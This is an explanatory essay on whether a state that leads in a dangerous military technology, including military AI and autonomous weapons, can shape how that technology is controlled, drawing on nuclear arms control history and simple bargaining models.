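# Whether leading in a military technology lets a state shape how its dangerous capabilities are controlled

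## What is being claimed, and what does control mean here?

Officials and strategists often argue that a state which leads its rivals in a dangerous military technology can set limits on how everyone uses it. They reason that the leader understands the weapon best, that other states want it or fear it, and that few rules about it work unless the leader agrees to them. A state that falls behind, they say, has to live with limits that others choose, or with none. Critics answer that the limits fail whoever leads, because the technology spreads, the leader's own systems go wrong, and private firms sell what governments would rather withhold. The case for leadership is at least as old as the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project to build the bomb, made a version of it in a 1945 memorandum. American officials have made it about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2020.

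### Kinds of lead and kinds of control

A state can lead by inventing a weapon first, by fielding it at scale first, or by producing more of it than anyone else. Different states often hold these leads. The United States invented nuclear weapons, but Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, judged that Russia and China can now enlarge their nuclear forces quickly while the United States struggles to maintain its existing arsenal. France experimented with tear gas grenades early in the First World War, but Germany took the lead in fielding poison gas when it became the first to use chlorine on a large scale, at the Second Battle of Ypres. The extreme form of lead is a monopoly, where no rival has the weapon, and it usually doesn't last long.

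"Control" covers four different things:

- A state can govern its own systems. A Pentagon directive of 2012, number 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve any lethal autonomous weapon (one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action) before development starts and again before troops receive it.
- It can decide who else gets the technology. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among supplier states, limit their exports of certain classes of missile.
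- It can influence how others use what they already have. In the 1970s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authority.
- It can shape the agreed rules. In the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of theirs.

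A state can have one of these and lack another. Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon. While it was in force, the Chinese manufacturer Ziyan was advertising its Blowfish A3 armed drone as able to carry out autonomous lethal strikes, and China was exporting such drones.

A state can also have influence over a rival's conduct without full control of its own forces. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, recount how Britain and Germany limited their bombing to military targets at the start of the Second World War, partly because each feared retaliation. Each therefore had some influence over the other's conduct. In August 1940, German crews flew off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. Germany lost its influence over British bombing because it could not fully control its own aircraft.

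### Arms control as a part of strategy

Arms control here means agreed or reciprocated restraint on developing, testing, holding or using weapons. The modern idea comes largely from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the nuclear strategist Morton Halperin. Until then, Washington and Moscow had traded plans for general and complete disarmament that, according to Michael Krepon's *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), each side designed so that the other would refuse. Schelling and Halperin started from the more modest observation that even enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. They concluded that the aims of arms control and of national military strategy "should be substantially the same".

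Schelling's *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960) takes deterrence as given and asks how to improve it. A state whose retaliatory force can survive a surprise attack has no need to fire early for fear of losing its weapons, and its rival gains little by striking first. Each side therefore has a stake in the safety of the other's retaliatory force as well as its own. Limiting the weapons that threaten such forces can make both sides safer, even if neither ends up with fewer weapons, so a leading state may lose nothing by accepting a limit.

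*The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes stability, Schelling's aim, from two other motives, disarmament and advantage. A state seeking advantage tries to write limits that bind its rivals more tightly than itself. There is a serious case for this: if some states are more prone to war than others, keeping the peaceful ones ahead may prevent wars. But the case depends on correctly identifying the peaceful states, and a leading state is not the best judge of that. Even Schelling did not pursue stability alone. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, cites a July 1961 memorandum to President Kennedy on the Berlin crisis, in which Schelling treated limited nuclear strikes as a way of bargaining with Moscow by raising the risk of general war. A government can want both mutual safety and a usable threat, but the threat works only if some of the danger remains.

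States have several tools for restraint. Treaties are legally binding. Péczeli says they make inspections and settling disputes much easier, but require long bargaining and a ratification fight at home. A political commitment is a promise without legal force that governments can quickly make or drop. Norms are shared expectations about acceptable conduct, written down or not. In February 2023, the US State Department tried to start one with its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of practices the United States adopted for itself in the hope that others would follow.

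Unlike all of these, export controls, which restrict sales or transfers of a technology abroad, do not require a rival's consent. Péczeli counts them as arms control, and notes that since Russia's invasion of Ukraine governments have increasingly seen them as a way to hold an adversary back. A leading state that uses them this way decides who gets the technology without agreeing to any restraint on itself.

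Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Inspectors do this for the Chemical Weapons Convention; for the first US-Soviet limits on strategic arms, each side relied on its own intelligence. The openness needed to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war, a standing difficulty that Lamberth and Scharre take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Software makes this worse, because an inspector would have to see the code. Lamberth and Scharre still think states could verify some limits on military AI, for instance through a weapon's visible physical features or restrictions on computing hardware. They also found that an agreement's legal status has had little to do with its success, and that states complied mostly because they expected rivals to answer a violation in kind.

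### Official statements of the claim for AI

The American statements from 2020 to 2024 differ in what they claim. In the State Department paper *Strategic Stability and the Global Race for Technology Leadership*, Ford (2020) argued that the technology race might matter at least as much as nuclear competition for peace between the great powers. Ford thought limits on particular types of weapon were poorly suited to emerging technologies. Ford's remedy was to cultivate technology at home and in like-minded states and to deny it to China. In this version, leadership keeps the peace more by preserving a balance of power than through agreed rules.

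The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an American advisory body that reported in 2021, gave leadership a more direct role. Its chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* states that unchecked use of such weapons around the world could escalate conflicts unintentionally. It argues that the United States "should and must" lead the effort to reduce that risk because of its technical expertise, its military prowess, and its clear and public policies on using such weapons. The third reason concerns how well the United States governs its own systems, rather than its lead in technology.

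The same commissioners opposed a global ban because states had not agreed on a definition of the weapons, nobody could verify compliance, and they expected Russian or Chinese promises to be "empty ones". Yet they also urged the United States to seek a pledge from Russia and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, while admitting that nobody could verify that either. The two positions are compatible, since such a pledge can reassure even without inspection, and it would have required nothing of the United States that it was not already doing. But they do suggest that the commission saw the leading state as having the most influence over controls that required the least from it.

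The fullest official version of this claim is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which President Biden issued in October 2024. It says that losing the American lead in AI would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide", while keeping it would help like-minded parties reduce misuse and accidents. The White House cited as precedents the American part in building the nonproliferation regimes for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and in laying the foundations of internet governance. It did not show that American technology, rather than American diplomacy or a Soviet interest in the same outcome, had produced them.

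The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) counted 56 states that had joined the declaration on military AI. This is decent evidence that the United States could gather signatures, but weak evidence about the signatories' conduct, because outsiders can hardly check whether they do what the declaration describes.

These documents reflect an earlier policy. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to adopt AI faster and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, revoking some Biden-era restrictions.

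### The argument in five premises

Laid out in full, the case for leadership needs five things to be true.

1. The state is ahead. It matters in which sense, and who holds the lead. The White House conceded in 2024 that the recent advances in AI had come mostly from outside government, so "the United States is ahead" may mean that some American companies are.

2. The lead lasts long enough to use. Treaties take years to negotiate, and Ford's own survey of military revolutions has the leading state often losing its place when another masters the next one.

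3. The lead supplies means of influence. Others must want something the leader has, or fear something it can do. Their expectations count here as much as the present balance. Péczeli thinks a broad arms control proposal very unlikely to succeed while Russia and China believe they can outcompete the United States, and more likely to succeed once they stop believing it.

4. The state wants to use that influence for restraint. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* describes a Cold War pattern in which the Soviet Union, usually behind, often called for bans on weapons it did not yet have, while the United States, often ahead, called for freezes. Péczeli adds a domestic problem: it is hard to persuade voters and legislators to pay for an advantage whose only purpose is to be bargained away.

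5. The state governs its own systems. A leader whose weapons misfire, or whose designs leak, is in a poor position to ask others for care. The NSCAI judged that existing Pentagon procedures were good enough to field safe and reliable autonomous weapons, and saw little evidence that American competitors had anything equivalent.

Different kinds of control depend on different premises. A state needs no lead to govern its own systems, and even the least advanced army could adopt a rule like Directive 3000.09. Deciding who else gets the technology requires a lead and something to withhold, but the leader need not restrain itself. The argument needs something like all five premises only when the aim is agreed rules that make the weapons less dangerous, including the leader's own. A successful export control is therefore weak evidence that the state imposing it could also have negotiated a treaty.

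### Early engagement and the rival claim

Proponents often add that a state should join the rule-making early, while the technology is new and its uses are unsettled, because latecomers find the rules already written. This is separate from the claim about leading, because a state can join early without a lead and a leader can stay out. It has some support. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a ban may be easier to reach when armed forces do not yet depend on the weapon, and that later agreements tend to build on earlier ones. Limits agreed before a weapon is widely fielded are called anticipatory arms control.

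Early rules can also be too narrow. Before 1914 the European powers banned poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, so the ban did not cover the chlorine that Germany released from canisters at Ypres. Early talks may also produce little. States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members negotiate in Geneva by consensus. Twelve years later, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes the progress as halting at best, largely because of disputes over what counts as an autonomous weapon and what "meaningful human control" requires.

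The strongest rival claim is that states lose control of a dangerous technology regardless of who leads. Loss of control here means that the technology has effects the state that built it did not intend, whether through accident, unforeseen behaviour, sabotage, theft or spread. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, argued along these lines in *Technology Roulette*. Some of the best support comes from the NSCAI commissioners, who favour American leadership. They called AI algorithms "inherently transmissible" and expected regulators to have particular trouble with makeshift autonomous weapons built from commercial parts. Critics of the commission, writing in Just Security, went further and argued that the factors it had listed as escalation risks, including system failures and unknown interactions in combat, make autonomous weapons inherently unpredictable. If they are right,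 careful testing by a responsible leader reduces the danger but does not remove it.

The word "regardless" makes the rival claim hard to establish, because critics have to show that leading made no difference to the outcome. Leaders have failed to contain weapons many times, but those failures do not show whether things would have gone worse with another state in the lead, or with none. Proponents have a similar problem, because a limit that a leading state signed supports their claim only if the lead helped to bring it about.

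## By what routes could a lead become influence over other states?

A lead in a weapon affects how that weapon is controlled only if it changes what other governments do. This could plausibly happen by five routes. The leader can trade limits on its own weapons for limits on a rival's, or attach conditions to what it supplies. Other states may copy its conduct. The leader may have extra influence when governments draft rules, and it can show others how to make their weapons safer. Each route requires something different of the leader, and most influence only some of the states whose conduct matters.

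### Exchange

In an exchange, the leader offers to limit a weapon that a rival fears if the rival gives up something in return. The rival accepts if the deal looks better than what it would face otherwise. The standard example is the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. The weapon need not exist yet, but the rival has to believe that the leader will build it without a deal and hold back with one.

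Verification helps with the second of those beliefs. Brookings' *Jettisoning arms control endangers America's edge in great-power politics* gives a good example. Washington had believed that Soviet nuclear tests were exceeding the 150-kiloton limit in a treaty that neither side had ratified. In 1987, the two sides agreed to let each other's monitors measure one test in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk. The measurements showed that the Soviet Union was within the limit, and both states ratified the treaty.

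Exchange fails if the rival has nothing the leader wants, or if the leader would rather keep the weapon. Missile defence illustrates the second problem today. President Putin has repeatedly demanded binding limits on missile defences before any talks on further nuclear reductions, so Washington has something to trade. But Péczeli thinks the United States is unlikely to accept a cap on interceptors. Linton Brooks, a former head of the agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, has made a more modest proposal. The two states would tell each other how many interceptors they planned to deploy, and where, over a period such as ten years. They would update the plans annually and give perhaps three years' notice of any change. The United States would offer predictability but keep the capability, so it would give up less than under a cap and presumably get less in return.

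Leading states are also drawn to limits that apply equally to everyone but constrain them less. Brookings defends the ban on nuclear test explosions partly because it preserves an American advantage. The United States has conducted more tests than all other countries combined, and has the most advanced methods for checking its warheads without testing. This argument may appeal to American senators, but the same facts give China a reason to refuse. China signed the test ban treaty anyway, in 1996, which suggests that a limit can favour the leader and still be worthwhile for other states.

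### Supply

A leader that makes something others need can sell it on conditions, for example that the buyer will not pass it on or will use it only for certain purposes. For this to work, the buyer must have no comparable supplier, and the leader must be able to notice a breach. The leader must also have something left to withhold after the sale, such as spare parts, software updates or training, because a buyer that already has everything it needs can ignore the conditions.

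A leading state can use its control of supply to influence customers and allies more easily than rivals, but even allies may need persuading. During the early Cold War, the United States restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, in a survey of theories about how states come to agree on rules, explain that its allies had little reason to join in. The embargo's success at first depended almost entirely on American exports, so a smaller ally could keep trading with the East without ruining it. The American lead in technology gave Washington something to withhold, but Washington secured the allies' cooperation by tying export controls to Marshall Plan aid. A state with the same technology but less money might have failed to win that cooperation.

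Conditions on use are hard to enforce when civilian and military buyers are difficult to tell apart. Ford argued that China's policy of "Military-Civil Fusion" aims to remove the barriers between the two sectors. If so, a supplier can put little trust in a Chinese firm's promise of civilian use and must choose between selling anyway and refusing. Refusing works only if other suppliers refuse too, which is why Ford wanted like-minded states to coordinate their controls. Refusing also gives up any conditions the buyer might have accepted. A customer that Washington turns away, as it did some would-be buyers of armed drones, can buy from China without promising Washington anything.

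### Example

When a weapon is new, governments haven't settled what counts as acceptable use. The first state to use it openly shows others what the weapon can do, and that state's lawyers publicly argue that the use was lawful. A government that later wants to do something similar can cite both the use and the legal argument. Péczeli thinks restraint can spread in the same way: if influential states champion a practice for long enough, others may come to expect it and eventually build it into institutions. The 2023 American declaration on military AI was an attempt at this. It calls for, among other things, human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Péczeli expects such declarations to take effect slowly.

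This route works only if other states accept the leader as a model, which technology alone doesn't ensure. Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, draws on a distinction between control, the ability to determine outcomes by force if necessary, and authority, a right to act that others recognise. He argues that power without authority takes a lot of effort to exercise and is hard to sustain. A state with the best drones has more control than its rivals, but may have no more authority to say who can be a target.

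Other governments can adopt a rule and then ignore it. The political scientist Stephen Krasner called the history of sovereignty "organized hypocrisy" because rulers affirmed the norm of non-interference for centuries while regularly breaking it. If a leading state declares a policy and then breaks it, others may well do the same.

Other states can copy a leader's permissive practices as easily as its restraint. If one state argues that it may legally kill a suspect by drone in a country where it is not at war, every state that later buys drones can use the same argument. Governments also have a stronger motive to copy a weapon that worked than to copy limits on it. Even when restraint appears to spread, it's hard to know whether one state copied another. Two governments may both keep humans in charge of nuclear launches because each independently distrusts machines with the decision.

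### Drafting the rules

A delegation with engineers, lawyers and test data is well placed to write the first draft of an agreement. Its members can foresee which wording would restrict their own systems, and other delegations have to persuade them to change what they have already written. A limit on a weapon is also much less effective without the state that has the most of it, so other states may weaken the text to keep the leader in the negotiations.

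Technical expertise counts for less when governments don't see the question as technical. *Diverging Orbits* (Peterson 2004) compares two negotiations that were held at roughly the same time but ended differently, one on television broadcasting from satellites and one on remote sensing, the observation of the earth from space. Peterson attributes the difference to how governments understood each problem, which determined which moral and causal beliefs seemed relevant and whose expertise gave them a strong claim to take part. If delegates come to see a weapon mainly as a cause of civilian injuries, a surgeon may have more influence than the engineer who designed it.

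Concluding a deal takes more than material strength. Oran Young, whose work Hasenclever and colleagues review, distinguished three kinds of leadership in negotiations: turning resources into leverage, brokering compromises, and changing how others think about the problem. He argued that talks need at least two of these to succeed. A technological lead gives a state leverage and perhaps ideas, but a good broker can come from anywhere, and a delegate from a small state may find it easier to win trust.

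### Krasner's argument about who gets which agreement

Krasner's 1991 article on global communications gives the best account of how power affects the content of rules. Krasner pointed out that there are often several agreements that would benefit every state, and argued that power usually decides which one they reach. States may all want to reach the Pareto frontier, where no state can do better without another doing worse, but still fight over where on it to end up. In many theories of cooperation at the time, the main difficulty was reaching any mutually beneficial agreement, because each state fears the others will cheat.

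Game theorists call the simplest version the Battle of the Sexes. In Crooked Timber's *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes* (2024), two people want to spend time together, but one prefers Dungeons and Dragons and the other an arthouse film. Suppose, similarly, that two states are negotiating limits on naval drones. The leader builds a few long-range drones and the rival builds many cheap short-range ones. An agreement capping numbers would suit the leader and one capping range would suit the rival, but either would reduce the risk of an accidental war.

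| Outcome | Value to the leader | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement A (cap on numbers) | 3 | 1 |
| Agreement B (cap on range) | 1 | 3 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Both states prefer either agreement to no agreement. If each holds out for its favourite, both get 0. Once they have settled on A, the rival is unhappy with the terms, but walking out would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0.

Hasenclever and colleagues describe three ways Krasner thought a powerful state could get its preferred outcome. It can decide who takes part, perhaps by leaving out states that would support B. It can also move first. If the leader has already built its fleet around A and cannot easily change course, the rival has to choose between A, which is worth 1 to it, and no agreement, which is worth 0. Or the leader can change the payoffs with threats and promises. If it threatens to cut off trade worth 4 to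 the rival should B become the rule, B is then worth −1 to the rival, and A becomes the only agreement that both states prefer to no agreement. The threat has to be credible, and carrying it out may hurt the leader too.

Krasner's account of power and the theory of institutions he criticised can both be true. Keohane, whose own work was among Krasner's targets, notes that Krasner accepted this and saw the difference as one of emphasis. States may need institutions to reach any agreement, and their relative power may determine which agreement they reach.

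Cheating is often the main worry in arms control. It isn't in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, because neither gains by secretly departing from what they agreed. Even if the leader had chosen the text of an arms control agreement, a rival might do better by signing it and hiding a hundred extra drones than by complying.

The other difficulty is that rivals care about who gains more. Joseph Grieco, whom Hasenclever and colleagues also discuss, argued that states fear a competitor will later use its larger gains against them. He expected states to cooperate only when a deal roughly preserves the existing balance between them, and he expected this fear to be strongest between states close to war. Suppose the rival in the example subtracts the leader's extra gain from its own. Agreement A gives the leader 2 more than the rival,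 so the rival now values it at 1 − 2 = −1 and refuses. The leader then has to accept more even terms or offer compensation. A leader therefore probably has less power over an agreement's terms in arms control than in the telecommunications talks that Krasner studied.

### Safety help

The last route depends on a lead in making weapons safe rather than powerful. If a rival's warhead goes off by accident, or a rogue officer fires one, the leading state may be among the victims. It therefore has a reason to share methods for preventing this, and the rival has a reason to use them even if the two states agree on nothing else.

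Permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, are the best-known case. The United States first wanted them for its own weapons in Europe, many of which were in the hands of allied forces. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive show that officials worried about "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and about a deranged individual trying to fire one. Kennedy halted further deployments to allies until there were plans to install the locks.

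In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him that this would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some older bombs would get a mechanical combination lock over the arming plug's socket until something better was ready.

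Wiesner said the locks would give good protection against a lone individual and would deter troops from firing without orders in a crisis. They could not guarantee that a weapon would be useless to a foreign power that seized it, because that would require a mechanism to destroy the weapon if anyone tampered with it. Control also depended on who held the numbers that opened the locks. Commanders could keep them at a distant headquarters, but if they gave them to the American custodian beside the weapon, control would be much as it had been before.

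American disclosure of this technology to the Soviet Union had begun by December 1962, though some accounts date the sharing to the 1970s. That month John McNaughton, then the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. He explained the idea and the reasons for it but did not provide a blueprint. A few years later the State Department considered going further. In *Letter From the Ambassador at Large (Thompson)*, Thompson raised with McNaughton the possibility that the two states could exchange information on how they controlled their nuclear weapons. Moscow had been complaining that American control of the weapons stationed with allies was lax. Thompson thought the complaints were propaganda, but that top Soviet leaders might not know how extensive the American controls were. He doubted that they would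 agree to an exchange.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the technology involved explains why the United States has helped some rivals in this way and not others. A simple safety device is easy to share because engineers can design their own once they know that it exists and what it is for, without anyone revealing how a warhead works. Advanced locks are part of the weapon's electronics, and much of the skill in making them is hard to write down. Sharing them takes long contact between weapons scientists, who have to trust each other not to use that contact for spying or sabotage.

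This fits the early Soviet case, where the basic idea was enough, and the 1990s, when American and Russian laboratories built close working relationships and cooperated on warhead safety. It also helps to explain the failures with China and Pakistan, although both governments had reasons to want safer arsenals. Contacts with Chinese weapons scientists in the 1990s did not lead to a transfer of advanced locks. After 2001 Pakistan accepted American help with guarding its weapons but not American locks, in part because its officials feared that the locks would contain a hidden way to disable the weapons. The effect of complex technology is hard to separate from that of bad political relations, because there are only a handful of cases, all with the same donor, and bad relations also stop scientists from meeting.

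Even when safety help works, it gives the leading state only narrow influence. A Soviet general with a locked warhead could still fire it if the Kremlin sent the code. The United States could make unauthorised use less likely, but it gained no say over authorised use. A government with safer weapons may also feel able to spread them more widely or keep more of them ready to fire.

### Blocking a rule and obtaining one

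A lead can be enough for a state to block a rule but not enough to get one adopted. The naval drone example has so far assumed that having no agreement is worth 0 to both states, but a leader may do quite well in an unregulated competition. The table below keeps the values of A and B and changes only what each state expects if the talks fail.

| No agreement is worth, to the leader | No agreement is worth, to the rival | Agreements both prefer to none |
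|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A and B |
| 2 | 0 | A only |
| 4 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 2 | None |

With a moderate lead, worth 2, the leader can credibly refuse B, so the rival must choose between A and no agreement. Krasner also saw this as a source of power: the state that needs cooperation less can threaten to leave. With a larger lead, worth 4, the leader refuses A too, because it can block any rule and no longer wants one. In the last row, the rival expects to catch up, so each state vetoes the other's preferred text. A larger lead always makes it easier for the leader to refuse, but beyond some point it makes agreement less likely.

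A state can block an agreement by refusing its consent, and where governments decide by consensus, it doesn't even need a lead in the technology to do so. When delegates met in Geneva in 2026 to draft text on autonomous weapons, the smallest member of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had as much formal power to stop them as the United States. A state may also refuse while it waits for better terms. If an agreement will bind everyone for decades, its exact wording matters more, and both sides have more reason to hold out.

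The communications cases that Krasner studied show the same difference. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing, power was very unequal, states disagreed about basic principles, and no agreed rules emerged. A state with satellites did not need rules, because it could photograph other countries without their permission. Governments did create rules for radio frequencies, because a powerful transmitter is of little use if others broadcast on the same channel, and no state could solve that problem alone. Those rules also gave weaker states some influence. Hasenclever and colleagues note that each state had one vote in the International Telecommunication Union, so richer countries could not ignore poorer ones' demands for frequencies and satellite positions. But a later study found that reform came only once the poorer states had also gained material strength.

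Whether a military lead helps therefore depends partly on what the leading state wants. A state that mainly wants to keep using its own drones is like the satellite owner, and can get most of what it wants by refusing to sign an agreement that limits them. If it wants other states to keep their drones away from its ships, it needs their cooperation, as a broadcaster needs others to stay off its frequency.

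## Why do states rarely accept limits while they are ahead?

A leading state that expects to do well without an agreement has little reason to sign one. It tends to become more interested in limits once rivals catch up, because the weapon can then be used against it. By that time it has less to offer, since a rival will concede much less for limits on a weapon it also has than for limits on one it cannot match.

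### The value of a lead over ten years

Suppose a state has just built a new weapon and is deciding whether to accept a ban. It looks ten years ahead, and all the numbers here are invented. Each year in which it alone has the weapon is worth 10 to it. Each year in which a rival has the weapon too costs it 6, because the danger from the rival's weapons outweighs the usefulness of its own. A ban is worth 0. If the lead lasts L years, refusing the ban is worth

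10L − 6(10 − L) = 16L − 60.

The ban is better for the leader only if its lead (L) lasts less than 3.75 years. A leader that expects to stay ahead for eight years refuses the ban because it expects to gain 68 without it. If the lead then lasts only three years, the leader loses 12 and would have done better with the ban.

A leading state can believe its lead will probably be short and still have reason to reject the ban. If it expects the lead to last either three or eight years, it should prefer the ban only if it puts the chance of three years above 85%.

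The next table follows a leader that expects eight years and gets three. Each row counts only the years that remain.

| Years since the leader built the weapon | What it expects from refusing a ban | What it will actually get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | −12 |
| 1 | 58 | −22 |
| 2 | 48 | −32 |
| 3 | −42 | −42 |

For three years the leader sees no reason to negotiate. Then the rival reveals its own weapon, and the leader urgently wants a ban it could have had earlier.

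Enjoying three years alone and then agreeing to a ban would be worth 30 to the leader, which is better than a ban at the start, but the rival may no longer agree by then. If p is the chance that it will, waiting is worth 30 − 42(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above about 29%. So even a leader that correctly expects a short lead may refuse an early ban if it is moderately hopeful about getting one later. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, a Harvard seminar at the Belfer Center, the political scientist Justin Key Canfil warned against waiting because adversaries who learn to benefit from a technology may become reluctant to return to the negotiating table.

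### How secrecy hides the length of a lead

The leader in the table is wrong only about the length of its lead. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019, latest version May 2026) explains why such a mistake is hard to avoid. States keep new military technologies secret so that others can't steal or copy them, but secrecy also prevents each state from judging how far the others have got. By the time a first mover learns that others are following quickly, the technology is usually emerging or already in use.

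Canfil models this formally with "endogenous" learning, meaning that what states know about each other depends on their own actions. He shows how first movers get drawn into competitions they cannot win. In his account, banning a technology in advance is politically attractive only to an unusually far-sighted state with reason to suspect its lead will be short.

A simple calculation, separate from Canfil's model, shows how finding no sign of a rival's programme can mislead even a careful government. Suppose the leader initially thinks the rival is equally likely to be three or eight years behind. If the rival is three years behind, the leader's spies have a 20% chance each year of discovering its programme. If it is eight years behind, there is nothing to discover. After a year without a discovery, the leader should lower the chance that the rival is three years behind from 50% to about 44%,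 and after two years to about 39%. If the rival did start three years behind, the leader now has only one year of its lead left, yet correct reasoning has made it more confident that the lead is long.

Secrecy can also prevent a deal in which the rival pays the leader to accept a ban. Suppose that, over ten years, the rival loses 8 in each year that only the leader has the weapon and 6 in each year that both have it. If both expect an eight-year lead, the rival expects to lose 76 without a ban and would pay up to that much for one. The leader would accept anything above 68, so they can agree on a price. But if the rival knows it will catch up in three years while the leader still expects eight, the rival expects to lose only 66 and won't pay enough to satisfy the leader. The rival could settle the disagreement by showing the leader its programme, but that might invite sabotage or a faster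 race.

More openness would not necessarily make the competition safer. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states that trade safety against performance as they race to field a dangerous technology. They find that revealing rivals' capabilities can reduce risk by showing a state that it is far enough ahead to be careful, but can also increase risk by showing it that a rival is close behind, which gives it a reason to give up safety for performance.

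Uncertainty can also sometimes create the conditions for arms control, particularly when it comes from instability inside a country, as the political scientist Jane Vaynman describes in a book. According to CSIS's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), one way this happens is that states hedge by making agreements with light monitoring. A leading state would hedge this way only if it had real doubts about its position, and the one in the example has too few doubts to do so.

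### Weather weapons and the seabed

Canfil tests the theory against original data on anticipatory agreements since 1850 and against two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems. According to his seminar, such bans are far more common than even supporters of arms control had suggested. They could still be rare compared with the number of new weapons. An early example is the declaration against dropping explosives from balloons, which New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* lists among the results of the 1899 Hague conference. The first powered aeroplane flew four years later, so hardly any government had a bombing force to give up.

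*Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War* (Vöneky, 2020) calls the 1976 Environmental Modification Convention, the agreement on weather weapons, an outlier in arms control law. From 1967 to 1972, the United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to make rain fall on North Vietnamese supply routes. After the press exposed the operation, the US Senate urged a ban. The Soviet Union proposed a convention in 1974, and the two governments submitted identical drafts the next year. The convention prohibits hostile environmental modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. It does not prohibit research, and small-scale rainmaking may fall below its threshold.

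The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans its parties from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast. The Soviet Union first proposed removing all military installations from the seabed. The United States refused, partly because it relied on underwater listening equipment to track Soviet submarines. The United States agreed to give up seabed launchers, which neither side had deployed, and kept the listening equipment, in which it was ahead. Both states also kept their missile submarines, which could do the same job as fixed launchers and were harder to find.

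These agreements fit Canfil's theory if officials accepted them because they expected rivals to catch up. But officials may have thought that the weapons weren't worth much. In the ten-year example, suppose sole possession is worth 1 a year instead of 10, and shared possession is still worth −6. Refusing a ban is then worth 7L − 60, so the leader should accept one even if it expects to stay ahead for eight years. Canfil's seminar allowed for this explanation, since it emphasised what officials thought a technology would be worth to their own state. The agreements alone don't show which explanation is right, so historians also need to know what leaders believed about their rivals at the time, including when they refused limits.

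### Maurer's case for refusing

The historian John Maurer thinks that a leader is often right to refuse. Maurer (2021), in *Arms Control Among Rivals*, advises the United States to practise "competitive arms control", in which a state negotiates to improve its military position. He recommends three rules:

- Avoid limiting weapons in which the United States has a decisive advantage, such as missile defences.
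- Seek equal limits on forces in which it can compete but can't dominate, such as strategic nuclear forces.
- Accept a rival's advantage in weapons that it doesn't want to compete in, such as shorter-range nuclear weapons, especially if the rival makes concessions on something more important.

Maurer argues that a state gains little in the short term by trading away its strengths. Equal limits in other areas suit the United States because they leave its more durable advantages, such as its alliances, untouched. He also thinks only a strong defence programme will persuade rivals to negotiate. In *Future European Contributions to Arms Control*, he similarly advises European governments to compete now so that adversaries will negotiate seriously and make meaningful concessions later.

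Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, notes that Soviet leaders rejected early American proposals that would have frozen the American nuclear lead. The one major agreement of that period, the 1963 test ban, came only after the Soviet Union had caught up in atmospheric testing. The United States did better, he argues, with limits that looked equal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated both sides' land-based intermediate-range missiles but did not cover missiles launched from aircraft and ships, where the United States was stronger. Limits on missile launchers in the 1970s similarly left the United States free to put several warheads on each missile.

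A state that follows this advice gives up the influence over controls that its lead is supposed to bring, because it refuses to discuss the weapon its rivals most want to limit. Maurer accepts that limits may become more desirable as rivals catch up, but by then the leader has lost much of what it could have traded.

If every state followed the advice not to limit its own strengths, some deals that would help everyone would also be impossible. Suppose one state leads in missile defence and another in hypersonic missiles. Each gains 10 from its own lead and loses 12 from the other's, so each would be better off by 2 if both gave up their leads.

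Maurer could reply that a leader rarely gets the chance to make such a trade. In a workshop memo quoted in NPEC's *Towards More Competitive Long Term Arms Control*, he argued that "large, obvious asymmetries" make talks "all but impossible". The Soviet refusals partly support him, but the Soviet Union was rejecting limits that would have kept it in second place. Its refusals are weaker evidence of how a rival would respond if the leader offered to give up its advantage, because leaders seldom make that offer.

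The INF Treaty is better evidence for Maurer's advice to compete than for the claim that leaders set limits. The Soviet Union had deployed a new missile, the SS-20, that threatened Western Europe. NATO responded by deploying American missiles while offering to negotiate. Having a programme that the Soviet Union wanted to stop gave the United States something to trade, whether or not it led in that class of missile.

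### Why inspection can be dangerous

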